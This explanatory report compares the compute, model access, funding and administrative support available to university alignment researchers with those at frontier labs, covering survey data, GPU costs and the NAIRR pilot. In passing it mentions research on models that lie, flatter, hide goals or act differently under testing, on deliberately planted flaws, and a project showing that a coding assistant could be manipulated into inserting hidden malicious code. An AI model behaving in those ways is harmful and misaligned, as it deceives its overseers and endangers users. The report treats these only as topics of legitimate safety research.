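# What institutional support university alignment researchers lack compared with frontier lab researchers

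## What alignment experiments need and who supplies it

Alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment by whether a model tends to apply its abilities in ways that fit people's intentions, values or norms. Those people may be the model's developers, its users or society as a whole. The field overlaps with other technical safety work, such as testing whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and the same people often do both.

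Some of these researchers work for frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Anthropic has one permanent team that studies how its models work internally and another that examines what those models could do in cybersecurity and biology. Other researchers work in universities, typically in groups made up of a professor and a few doctoral students. The two groups ask similar questions, but their experiments require chips, access to a model, working software and money available at short notice, which labs and universities supply very unequally.

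### How a model is trained and run

Most alignment experiments study large neural networks. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. During training, the network makes a prediction, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The trained weights are, for practical purposes, the model, so anyone who has the file of weights can run the model, examine its internal workings and alter it.

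Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Most of these are graphics processing units (GPUs), which can do many calculations at once. The result is a base model that has broad knowledge but has not been trained to behave in any particular way. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller, selected dataset and use reinforcement learning to reward outputs they want and penalise those they don't. These later stages take less computing power than pre-training but much more human labour.

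Using a trained model also takes GPUs, because the model computes each answer anew. A company that keeps its weights private usually sells access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send text to the company's servers and receive the model's output without giving the customer access to the weights. Other developers release open-weight models, which anyone may download, but users have to find the hardware to run them.

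### Five kinds of work and their inputs

Alignment research can be sorted into five kinds by the resources it uses, which is more useful for working out who can do it than the usual sorting by aim. The *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, by a postdoctoral researcher at the academic centre CHAI, follows the usual approach. It starts with teaching models human-aligned objectives, then moves to keeping them aligned when people cannot easily check their work. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* arranges about 800 links by research agenda.

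Theoretical research costs the least. A theorist might try to prove under what conditions a system that pursues a goal would still let people correct it. This work requires a salary and uninterrupted time, but no engineers, no access to a company's model, and hardly any hardware beyond what AI assistants run on. A good mathematics department can therefore supply nearly everything a lab can.

Testing behaviour means putting a model in a situation and recording, for example, whether it lies under pressure, flatters the user, or behaves differently when it can tell that someone is testing it. An API is often enough, and the main expense is paying for the model's output. Gil and Jha (2024) called querying existing models generally the least expensive operation in generative AI research, in their *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources* for the US National Science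 Foundation (NSF). That is less true now, because newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which uses more computing per question, and many tests now concern AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools. To test an agent, an engineer has to build it a convincing workplace with files, accounts and other software. Researchers also need the money available when a new model comes out, or their results will describe the previous one.

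Interpretability, the study of a model's internals, starts from the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. A researcher can train a small detector on those numbers (probing) or alter them mid-computation to see how the model's behaviour changes (steering). The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* entry lists detecting hidden goals as one use. An ordinary API does not expose these numbers, so the researcher needs the weights, or a company willing to run the analysis. The researcher also needs enough GPU memory to hold the model. Gil and Jha observed that a large model may need large hardware merely to run, so even exploratory work that everyone regards as very small has a minimum cost. If the model does not fit on one machine, the group also needs someone who knows how to split it across several.

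Fine-tuning experiments change a model and then examine the result. For example, a team might deliberately train a flaw into a model and check whether an auditing method finds it. The hardware must have room for both the model and the weight corrections computed during training, and the researcher needs either the weights or a company's fine-tuning service. A single run may be affordable, but it provides little evidence on its own. The team also has to vary the data, repeat the training to rule out chance, and add control conditions, using each result to decide what to try next. Fast funding therefore matters more here than in theoretical work, which can continue during a three-month wait for money.

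The last kind of experiment changes how a frontier model is trained, for example by removing some documents from its pre-training data or rewarding different conduct, and it needs every input at once. Gil and Jha ranked pre-training from scratch as the most expensive of the common workflows. They considered it beyond most academics to study which parts of a pre-training corpus give rise to which abilities. Prompting or fine-tuning an existing model cannot answer that question, and a small model may not be representative of a large one. Researchers outside the frontier labs do run smaller versions of these experiments, but the full-scale version needs a company's consent. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), cited by Bengio and colleagues and written by O'Brien and colleagues, including Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, filtered pre-training data to build tamper-resistant safeguards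 into open-weight models.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI development in general needs both researchers and computing power, and that plenty of one does not make up for having none of the other. Researchers supply the ideas worth testing, and they need computing power to learn which ones work. Tadepalli borrows a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by computing to the power 0.45. On this formula, a team with a hundredth of the computing of an equally able team would advance at about an eighth of the speed.

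The formula probably overestimates what the poorer team can do in some cases and underestimates it in others. It assumes that output changes smoothly with resources, but experiments have thresholds. A team without enough memory to hold a model cannot run it at all, even at an eighth of the speed. The formula also leaves out whether the team has permission to work with the model. For theory, it underestimates the poorer team, because the exponent on computing should be close to zero.

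### One project in two settings

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model becomes more honest if its training data include many documents in which an AI system admits its own mistakes. To test this, the researcher could train one copy of a model with these documents and a second copy with the same amount of unrelated text, then put both in situations that reward false answers and count how many each gives. The comparison below describes a hypothetical project, and the details vary by employer.

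| Step | Lab employee | Doctoral student |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a model | Asks for a saved copy of the company's own model from partway through training | Downloads an open-weight model small enough for the hardware at hand |
| Prepare the data | Asks the data team for the original training mixture and adds the documents | Assembles a substitute from public text, then writes the new documents or pays for a model to generate them |
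| Get GPUs | Asks for a share of the company's pool | Uses the group's own machines, joins the queue for the campus cluster, applies for national computing time, or buys cloud time from a grant |
| Train both copies | Uses training code that colleagues maintain, and asks an engineer when a run crashes | Adapts public code, installs it and repairs whatever breaks |
| Measure honesty | Runs the company's existing tests and adds new ones | Builds or borrows tests, and buys API credits if a stronger model is to grade the answers |
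| Repeat with variations | Asks for more of the pool | Rejoins the queue, or applies again |
| Try it at full scale | Proposes the change for the next model the company trains | Publishes, and hopes that a lab takes it up |

The lab employee and the student may end up answering different questions. The employee can learn whether the documents change a model that customers will use, while the student will probably learn whether fine-tuning on them changes a much smaller model that somebody else trained on data the student may never have seen. The student's result is still useful, but its relevance to frontier models remains a hypothesis.

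Alignment researchers at Anthropic compete for computing with paying customers and with the teams building the next model. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes the company's stock-market registration statement, which describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use, and states that demand has historically exceeded capacity. By the company's own estimate, safety work used about 6 percent of its research computing, though Gan notes that this figure rests on best-effort labels for a single week in July 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds the company's caveat that safety research usually needs far less computing than frontier training, so the share is a poor measure of effort. The caveat suits Anthropic's interests, but it is consistent with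 the sorting above, where only one of the five kinds of work involves training a frontier model.

The columns differ most in who decides on a request for computing time, and on what basis. Colleagues who can ask about last night's failed run decide on an employee's request, while strangers decide on a student's from a plan fixed in advance. Gil and Jha observed that a proposal for national computing time must describe the work and its expected outcome, which suits exploratory AI research badly because failed runs keep changing the plan. The leading AI conferences have frequent deadlines, and a slow queue can make a student miss a whole round of submissions. The student may also be the group's system administrator. Participants in the NSF workshop described doctoral students who replace failing machines and upgrade software libraries, work that researchers running similar experiments in industry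 do not have to do.

Academics have to do administrative work to get and manage research funding. In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, Allen and Taufer (2026) list what an academic does before any research begins: find a funding call, assemble a team, prepare and justify a budget, write data and computing plans, and satisfy the university's own rules. An award adds hiring, financial management, reporting and compliance, while the work put into a failed proposal goes uncompensated.

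*The Alignment Project*, a grant programme run by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI, has offered researchers cash, cloud computing, API credits and an expert to talk to. These closely match the gaps in the right-hand column. The institute says the computing enables experiments "beyond typical academic reach". Researchers still have to apply to the institute, which weighs the sum requested, the project's length and its technical requirements.

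### Why universities matter, and how they differ

One reason to do alignment research in universities, even if labs have better tools, is that universities train the researchers, including those the labs later hire. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) adds that academics can pursue ideas with no immediate commercial use. Academics also do not sell the models they study. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) warns that researchers may keep their formal academic freedom and still lack the means to investigate the systems that shape public life.

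Universities also publish many papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counted 4,851 papers from 611 academic institutions, against 1,425 from 163 companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared five AI companies with six leading American universities and found that the companies had published fewer than half as many papers on generative AI (1,527 against 3,578) but had received more citations (about 120,000 against 79,000). The companies' citation lead was even larger in safety and reliability research, especially in alignment and testing. Some of that lead probably reflects the fame of the companies' models, since people who use a model tend to cite the paper that introduced it. Some may reflect experiments that only the companies could run.

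People in the field also disagree. In the interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a policy manager at a nonprofit favoured universities for research on human subjects because they offer ethical oversight and neutrality. Another interviewee suspected that the AI safety community is somewhat prejudiced against traditional academia because it believes much of the good research has come from elsewhere.

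Academic independence has limits. Gil and Jha reported that university researchers rely on companies' goodwill for some key resources, and that many professors spend part of their week in industry, often on work they may not publish. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the backers of the Alignment Project.

Universities also differ widely. Allen and Taufer examined 146 American universities in the top category for research activity. In states that belong to an NSF programme for strengthening research capacity, the median university spent 6.1 million dollars a year on computing research, compared with 14.9 million elsewhere. The gap between the extremes is widening among computing departments that grant doctorates, where spending at the 90th percentile rose from 28.5 to 45.5 million dollars in the latest year of survey data while spending in the bottom quarter barely changed. A student whose department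 owns a large cluster and whose supervisor works one day a week at a lab may be closer to the left-hand column of the table than to a student at a college with a single AI professor. Small departments also tend to lack anyone who can coach a newcomer through an application for national computing time.

Independent nonprofits, which neither sell frontier models nor teach degrees, are a third setting, and they can focus on a single kind of work. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, published an assessment in November 2026 of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic announced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would embed outside evaluators and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. If nonprofits fill those places, they will see more of a frontier lab than almost any professor does.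 Nonprofits also compete with universities for money. The Alignment Project's grants were open to both academic and nonprofit teams, according to City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic*.

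## How much computing hardware university researchers have

University AI researchers typically have one to eight GPUs for an experiment and can keep them for days at a time, according to *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024). The paper surveyed academics for three weeks in April 2024, recruiting them by word of mouth, on Twitter and in Slack channels shared by researchers from several universities. Fifty people at 35 institutions in various countries replied, about 60 percent of them doctoral students.

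The survey asked what one person or project could use, which is more informative than the size of a cluster shared by hundreds of people. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days. Some better-supplied respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Eighty-five percent had no budget to rent cloud computers, so they depended on machines their institution owned. Sixty-six percent rated their satisfaction at 3 or lower on a five-point scale, where 3 meant "I can run many but not all experiments that I wish to".

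The most common GPUs were the RTX 3090, a desktop card with 24 gigabytes (GB) of memory that cost about $1,300 in 2024; the A6000 (48 GB, $4,800); and the A100 (80 GB, $19,000), which is built for data centres. Only 10 percent of respondents could use the H100, then the newest data-centre model, which cost about $30,000.

Fifty volunteers are a small sample, and people unhappy with their hardware may have been more likely to answer, but larger studies of published papers found about the same number. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* found a median of four GPUs in papers accepted between 2022 and 2024. The best figures for 2025 come from *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026), which examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on natural language processing. Only 11.7 percent of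 the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more. The median set-up had a theoretical top speed of 1,248 trillion operations a second, equal to that of four A100s. The A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, was still the most common GPU that year.

Published GPU counts are probably a little low. The first of these studies also surveyed 229 first authors and was able to compare their answers with the published counts for 140 papers. First authors reported using more GPUs than the paper stated in 46 percent of these cases, and fewer in 15 percent. Some of the unreported GPUs were used for experiments that were left out of the paper.

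### Who has the rest

The median is four GPUs, but access is very uneven. Lee, Puerto and colleagues (2023), in *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*, surveyed the main professional society for language-processing research in July 2021. Of 312 respondents, 229 estimated how many GPUs they could use, and together they had about 11,200. Fifteen people, each with more than 100 and some with as many as 3,000, had 85.6 percent of the total, while 62 percent of those who gave an estimate had fewer than eight. Of all respondents, 57.4 percent had been unable to run an experiment that mattered to one of their projects in the previous year because they lacked the hardware.

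Lee and colleagues expected a gap between academia and industry but did not find a statistically significant one. Employees of large companies reported more GPUs than professors and students did, but no two groups differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. They concluded that a few extreme outliers, about 6 percent of respondents, accounted for most of industry's apparent advantage. This is weaker evidence of equality than it may seem, because a comparison of averages can detect very little when one person has 3,000 GPUs and most have fewer than eight. The outliers are also the respondents most like frontier lab employees.

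*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) did find a gap, using papers and models instead of a questionnaire. In 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in the field, teams with industry authors reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams' hardware. Some industry teams had about the same equipment as academics, but around 30 percent had better equipment than the best-equipped academic team.

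The same researchers also tracked 650 notable models over several decades and picked out the quarter that used the most computing for their time. Academic labs produced about 65 percent of these in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s. Besiroglu and colleagues blame the decline first on a lack of funding, then on a shortage of engineers who can run large clusters. They also point out that many leading industry groups belong to or partner with companies that sell cloud computing. By 2024, industry was making nearly 90 percent of notable models and academia none, according to figures that Allen and Taufer cite from the research organisation Epoch AI.

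The gap is much smaller in everyday research. Chen and colleagues found that papers with an industry author reported 84.8 percent more GPU capacity than other papers of the same year, venue and topic. A company employee writing an ordinary conference paper may therefore have only a moderate advantage over a professor. The gap is large when the employee can also use the machines that train the company's products.

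Campus clusters give a sense of what universities have to divide up. Gil and Jha describe a typical shared campus resource as a few hundred data-centre GPUs. Their workshop heard from several institutions:

- At Carnegie Mellon University, two departments shared about 450 GPUs among well over 200 active users.
- At Northeastern University, David Bau's lab, which studies the internals of large models, gave each researcher a workstation with roughly one 48 GB GPU. For bigger experiments the lab shared a handful of eight-A100 machines with the rest of the university.
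- A group at the University of Texas at Dallas had four V100s, the generation before the A100, and two smaller cards.

Australian institutions averaged 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users in 2024, or about one for every three users, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025).

Some universities have bought much more since then. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026) reports that the cluster at Harvard's Kempner Institute has roughly 1,100 GPUs, with priority for the institute's affiliates. In October 2026 the university was considering a second cluster of about the same size for everyone else, but had not decided how much to spend. Most purchases are far smaller. UVA Research News' *36 Grace Hopper Superchips Coming to UVA to Support Brain Data Research* (2026) describes 36 chips,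 bought with a federal grant, as one of the most powerful university resources for neuroscience in the country. University researchers can also use shared national machines such as Horizon in Texas, which opened to its first users in November 2026 (Yarbrough, *Horizon Opens to Early Users*, 2026).

Companies have far more GPUs. Stanford HAI noted in 2024 that Princeton announced a purchase of 300 H100s in the same week that Meta announced 350,000. xAI was training a single model on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, and Microsoft planned to have 1.8 million GPUs by the end of that year. These counts are two years old, and an alignment researcher at a company could use only part of the hardware, since most of it serves customers or trains products. Still, one percent of xAI's cluster would have been 1,000 GPUs, nearly as many as Harvard's institute had in 2026.

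University hardware is improving, but more slowly than frontier training is growing. The median capacity in the papers that Chen and colleagues studied rose almost fourteenfold between 2020 and 2025, doubling about every 16 months. Allen and Taufer report that the computing used to train notable models has doubled roughly every five months. The first figure measures the speed of a machine and the second measures the total work in a training run, so a university could in principle keep up by running its machines for longer, but students' deadlines limit how long a run can take.

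### What four GPUs can train

Khandelwal and colleagues also worked out how long it would take to train models on academic hardware. Their main example is Pythia-1B, an open language model with one billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. On four A100s, the same training would take 41 days with ordinary settings. With settings the researchers tuned, it would take 18 days, or 72 GPU-days, which is less than two-fifths of what the developers used.

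They left the model and its training recipe unchanged. Some of the savings involved no trade-off for the user. These came from software that translates the training code into faster instructions, hand-written versions of the slowest routines, and slightly less precise arithmetic where precision does not matter. Other methods save memory but would slow training on their own. For example, a GPU can discard intermediate results and recompute them later, or several GPUs can each store only part of the model. However, the freed memory lets each GPU process more examples at once, which in some set-ups cut the training time by as much as 71 percent.

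The right combination is hard to guess. There were up to 22 to choose from, and the best was on average 2.3 times as fast as the median. A student without an experienced engineer to ask could easily spend twice as long as necessary on the same machine.

The table gives the estimated training time in days, with the best settings, for five sizes of Pythia.

| Parameters | 4 RTX 3090s | 4 A100s | 8 A100s | 8 H100s |
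|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 410 million | 35 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 billion | 77 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 485 | 71 | 35 | 15 |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 170 | 77 | 32 |

The researchers estimated the length of these runs by timing a few training steps on random data and multiplying the time per step by the total number of steps. Real runs would take longer because of crashes and restarts.

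All five models train on the same amount of text, about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the differences within a column come from model size. The 6.9-billion-parameter model requires about seven times as much arithmetic as the 1-billion-parameter model, but training it takes nine times as long on four A100s and twenty-three times as long on four RTX 3090s, probably because the memory-saving methods that the smaller cards need slow training so much. Training also takes longer with more text. OLMo-1B is similar in size to Pythia-1B but trained on ten times as many tokens, which would take four A100s about half a year.

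Two of the five kinds of alignment research, theory and tests run through an API, need almost none of this hardware. Four GPUs are enough to test the behaviour of a modestly sized open-weight model.

For interpretability research, the limit is GPU memory. A parameter stored at the usual 16-bit precision takes two bytes, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs 14 GB and a 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 GB. The larger model just fits on two A100s, and using four leaves memory free for the analysis. Hardware like this is enough for a lot of useful research, and 57 percent of respondents to the 2024 survey were already using GPUs to analyse models.

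For fine-tuning, the memory must usually also hold the weight corrections and their running averages. This takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB for the smaller model and 1,120 GB for the larger. Eight A100s have 640 GB in total, which is too little for the larger model. Researchers often avoid this limit by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones, which works for many questions but restricts how far the model can change. Gil and Jha say that fine-tuning or running an existing model typically requires four to eight H100s. Participants in their workshop concluded that everyone in AI research will need a machine of about that size and that many will need 100 GPUs or more.

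University researchers can run pre-training experiments only on small models. In the honesty experiment from the previous section, the student would need six runs to put the documents into pre-training and train each of the two copies three times. With a one-billion-parameter model, these runs would take 108 days on four A100s, while the median project in the survey of first authors lasted 123 days in total. The student could finish in 72 days with a 410-million-parameter model, but a model that small may be too weak to show the behaviour being studied. Only 17 percent of respondents to the 2024 survey did any pre-training, and they kept to models of less than a billion parameters.

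### Why a count of GPUs understates the shortage

Two researchers with the same number of GPUs may have very different computing resources, partly because some chips are much faster than others. Eight RTX 3090s would need 30 days to train Pythia-1B, while eight H100s would need four. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* found no consistent difference between academia and industry in the number of GPUs, but it found that industry dominated the top of the range in calculating speed.

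University researchers also lose time waiting for GPUs. One respondent to the 2024 survey reported waits of "up to 2 to 3 days", and another said that waits grew much longer around conference deadlines. If each run takes a day, follows a three-day wait and depends on the result of the previous run, a student can complete seven or eight runs a month, while a colleague with a private machine could complete thirty. At the workshop chaired by Gil and Jha, Stella Yu of the University of Michigan said that jobs needing several GPUs tend to sit in the shared campus queue and never run.

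Researchers also can't always combine machines. GPUs that train one model have to exchange numbers at every step, and an ordinary office network is far too slow for this. In the 2024 survey, 41 percent of respondents said that their cluster could not run a job across more than one machine. Eight separate machines with four GPUs each can run many small experiments, but not one that needs all 32 GPUs. This makes the largest open-weight models impractical to study. A model with 600 billion parameters takes up 1,200 GB at 16-bit precision, nearly twice the memory of an eight-A100 machine. Compressing it to eight bits per parameter would make it fit, but would leave almost no memory for the measurements that an interpretability researcher wants to make.

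Renting from a cloud provider would solve several of these problems, since customers can get well-connected GPUs the same day and return them a week later. The main obstacle is price. Khandelwal and colleagues calculated that an eight-A100 machine cost less than $200,000 to own and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. At the reserved rate, one run of Pythia-1B on A100s costs about $3,200, compared with about $800 on a machine that the university owns and keeps busy for five years. This comparison uses 2024 prices and somewhat understates the cost of ownership because, as Gil and Jha point out, GPUs also need fast networks, power, cooling and technical staff.

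A department that owns its hardware has to buy for its average needs, so it runs short when its students all want the machines in the same weeks before a deadline. Renting hardware for the six-run experiment would cost about $19,000 at the reserved rate, although short rentals usually cost more per hour. A research grant might cover that, but a student with no cloud budget cannot spend it.

### Evidence that other shortages matter more

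*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that asked American AI researchers about their computing hardware. The team contacted people who had published in 20 leading journals and conferences, along with people in technical AI jobs found through LinkedIn. They ran pilots in late spring 2022, sent out the main survey in June and followed up with a few people in July. They received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Of those who finished, 67 percent worked in academia and 29 percent in industry.

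The respondents gave skilled people priority over computing. Ninety percent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52 percent for large amounts of computing and 51 percent for unique data. If their budget doubled, 52 percent would first hire researchers or programmers, while about a fifth would first buy computing. They had rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of computing, and 43 percent had rejected no projects for lack of computing in the past two years.

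Academics had spent less money than industry researchers on their most demanding project, but they did not report using significantly fewer GPU-hours. They were also no more worried that a lack of computing would hold back their future work.

This evidence is worth taking seriously because the sample is ten times the size of the 2024 survey's, and the researchers contacted people from a list instead of waiting for volunteers to see a post. Less than 2 percent of the people on the list responded, so they could still differ from those who didn't. But it is hard to see why academics with too few GPUs would be especially likely to ignore a survey about computing.

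The comparison between sectors is weaker because it counts an hour on an old desktop card the same as an hour on the newest data-centre chip. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may have been using cheaper and slower GPUs. The question about rejected projects is limited in a different way, because people rarely propose projects they know they cannot do. One respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Participants in the workshop on national resources described the same habit two years later. However, the respondent added that the areas where they were not blocked held several lifetimes' worth of projects, which suggests that hardware is not the whole problem.

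A minority of researchers also had a different experience from the average. Researchers who used more computing were more worried about getting enough of it, and academics among the heaviest users were the most worried group. Academics were also significantly more likely than industry researchers to say their needs had grown faster than their access.

The survey's overall result is a poor guide to alignment research in 2026, because an alignment researcher today has more in common with that minority of worried heavy users than with the average respondent. The respondents answered before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and described projects from as far back as 2017. Many worked on computer vision or robotics. Most experimental alignment research studies foundation models, which were then a much smaller part of the field. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model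 Research* reports that papers on these models rose from 2 percent of accepted papers at eight leading conferences in 2022 to almost 35 percent in 2024. The survey also did not single out alignment researchers or employees of frontier labs, so it cannot show that the two groups had similar hardware even in 2022.

The survey's finding about talent is more likely to hold, since a cluster produces no research without people to run it. But skilled labour may now be easier to find, because AI agents can do much of the programming that respondents wanted to hire people for. If so, hardware and money will more often limit research.

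More recent evidence against the importance of hardware comes from citations. Chen and colleagues compared papers from 2020 to 2023 on the same topic and from the same year. Papers with ten times as much GPU capacity ranked only 3.5 percentage points higher in citations, and capacity explained less than half a percent of the variation between papers. The fifth of papers with the most hardware accounted for at least 84 percent of the total capacity each year but no more than 32 percent of the citations. A small group with a good idea can evidently write an influential paper. But the data include only experiments that researchers managed to run and publish, so they cannot measure the value of those that were never run or published. They also omit most work done entirely through an API, because those papers seldom report GPUs.

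## What national research clouds and donated clusters have delivered

A national research cloud lets researchers apply through a central office for time on computers their university lacks. Public money pays for many of the machines, and companies may donate time on others. For a group with four GPUs and no cloud budget, this is one of the few ways to run a larger experiment. The most prominent example is the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the NSF leads. Charities and companies have also provided or promised computing that only safety researchers may use.

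### From application to first run

A NAIRR application is a request for machine time, and reviewers read it differently from a grant proposal. Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, set out the procedure for a research project as it stood in January 2026:

1. The researcher writes up to three pages on the scientific goal, the computing needed, the technical help wanted and the team's experience.
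2. At least two reviewers assess the request, in rounds that take place about once a month.
3. A committee with a member from every provider matches successful requests to machines. It may reduce the amount or move the project to a different system.
4. The researcher hears the result within three months.
5. Setting up access takes another one to three weeks.
6. The team uses its time within 12 months, reports on its progress and makes its results public.

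At the slow end, a researcher would wait about 16 weeks before running anything, while the median foundation-model project in the survey of first authors lasted less than 18 weeks in total. The promised wait used to be shorter. In May 2024, the University of Rhode Island told staff in *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024) that a request made by the 15th would have an answer by the end of the month. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* gave the end of the following month. Researchers now have longer to use the resources they receive, though. Projects under the first call were expected to finish within six months, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions*.

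Applicants must calculate how many GPU-hours each part of the work will take and show that they can start immediately. Dahan and colleagues list common reasons applications fail, including omitting this calculation and having no record of work at a similar scale. The need for a track record is a problem for the people NAIRR is meant to help, because a group that has only had four GPUs cannot show that it has run work on forty.

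NAIRR has since added a start-up award that partly solves this problem. It offers up to three months on a single system. Applicants submit an online form and an optional page of explanation, and reviewers answer within two weeks. A student can use the award to measure how fast the code runs and include the results in a larger request. It can also be enough on its own. A Cornell University team used a start-up award to build and test KnotGym, a simulation in which AI models tie and untie knots, and presented the work at NeurIPS.

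A NAIRR Pilot award may consist of GPU time, data storage, cloud credits or an allowance for using a company's model. It does not include salaries, so a professor who wins 20,000 GPU-hours has to find other money to pay the student who will use them. The pilot expects applicants to have other funding for the research itself.

### The American pilot

A task force that Congress had requested in 2020 published a plan for NAIRR in January 2023 and suggested starting with a pilot, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. The task force estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and the NSF opened the pilot in January 2024.

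NAIRR did not receive funding on the scale of the plan. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (June 2025) noted that Congress had not fully authorised or funded it. The NSF built the pilot largely from existing supercomputers, along with contributions from other agencies and companies. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* reports that 27 of the first projects went to NSF-funded machines and eight to machines supported by the Department of Energy.

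NSF lists $30 million in support from Nvidia, including $24 million of time on Nvidia's cloud, and $20 million in credits from Microsoft. Amazon promised to support at least 20 research projects. Voltage Park, a cloud company that joined later, promised one million hours on H100 GPUs and support for their users, according to NSF.

Only a few of these pledges were specifically for safety work. OpenAI promised up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and AI's effects on society. IBM's pledge included datasets and tests for safety and trust. Anthropic offered API access to ten researchers, but for projects related to climate change.

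By January 2026, the Nvidia, Amazon and Google clouds were "on pause" in the list that Dahan and colleagues presented. The companies may already have given everything they pledged, but the pause shows how much a research cloud built on donations can shrink from one year to the next. Applicants that month could still request time from Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park, or on the public machines.

Official counts of what the NAIRR pilot supported differ because they cover different things. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. In autumn 2026, NSF counted over 800 research projects. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports about 900 research teams and educators in the pilot's first two and a half years.

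These are all counts of awards, which don't measure how much researchers used what they were given. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programmes that give academics AI models or computing, including NAIRR. Seven reported no measure of use or outcomes. NAIRR does require progress reports from its researchers, so its administrators should know more than the award counts show.

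In September 2026, the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center runs with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Bruch describes its job as coordinating the providers, building a single national portal, training and supporting users, and finding out what prevents researchers from taking part. The award averages $7 million a year and pays for organisation and services, so it should make existing machines easier to use without adding many GPUs. More computing capacity has to come from elsewhere, such as the Horizon supercomputer in Texas.

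### How much of NAIRR went to safety

NAIRR began with a strong emphasis on safety. NSF announced at launch that the pilot would first support research on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", and the 2024 call for projects listed AI safety, reliability, security and privacy as a focus area. The January 2026 list instead includes methods that enable scientific discovery and "improve AI interpretability, security and trust". Most of its other items are about using AI in science, building open-source tools and training the workforce. An interpretability project still fits the new wording easily. Researchers studying whether a model deceives its supervisors, for example, would have to present their project as work on trust or have it compete as a secondary priority.

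The NSF's public summaries do not divide projects by topic, so they give no total for safety or alignment, and no list of the resulting papers. They do describe some relevant projects:

- Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette built MalInstructCoder to test whether someone could manipulate an AI coding assistant into inserting hidden malicious code while its output looked normal. They found that this was possible.
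- The National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University uses DeltaAI, a cluster in Illinois, for a service that will let American researchers examine the internal computations of large language models.
- A University of Utah project studied whether compressed models remain trustworthy.

The first 35 projects also included research into language model safety. Two of the five projects that the NSF highlighted after two years were relevant to safety, but officials pick such examples to show variety, so they are weak evidence of how many projects overall concerned safety. The three other NAIRR projects that Nvidia described in detail were on fluid simulation, chemistry and disease outbreaks, not safety.

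An outsider could produce a better estimate, because NAIRR publishes the title and abstract of each project. Sorting the projects would take some judgement, since one on reliable cancer diagnosis might count as trustworthy AI without having anything to do with alignment. NSF says its evaluation plan for fiscal 2026 was to examine either the pilot's lessons or its early results, in only one priority topic. Unless the evaluators chose safety as that topic, the results will not show what NAIRR did for it.

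### Who uses national computing

The universities with the most hardware of their own also use most of the shared hardware. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at universities in the top category for research activity made up about 71 percent of users of the NSF's national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. ACCESS, the NSF's general programme for sharing supercomputers, has served more than 2,000 institutions.

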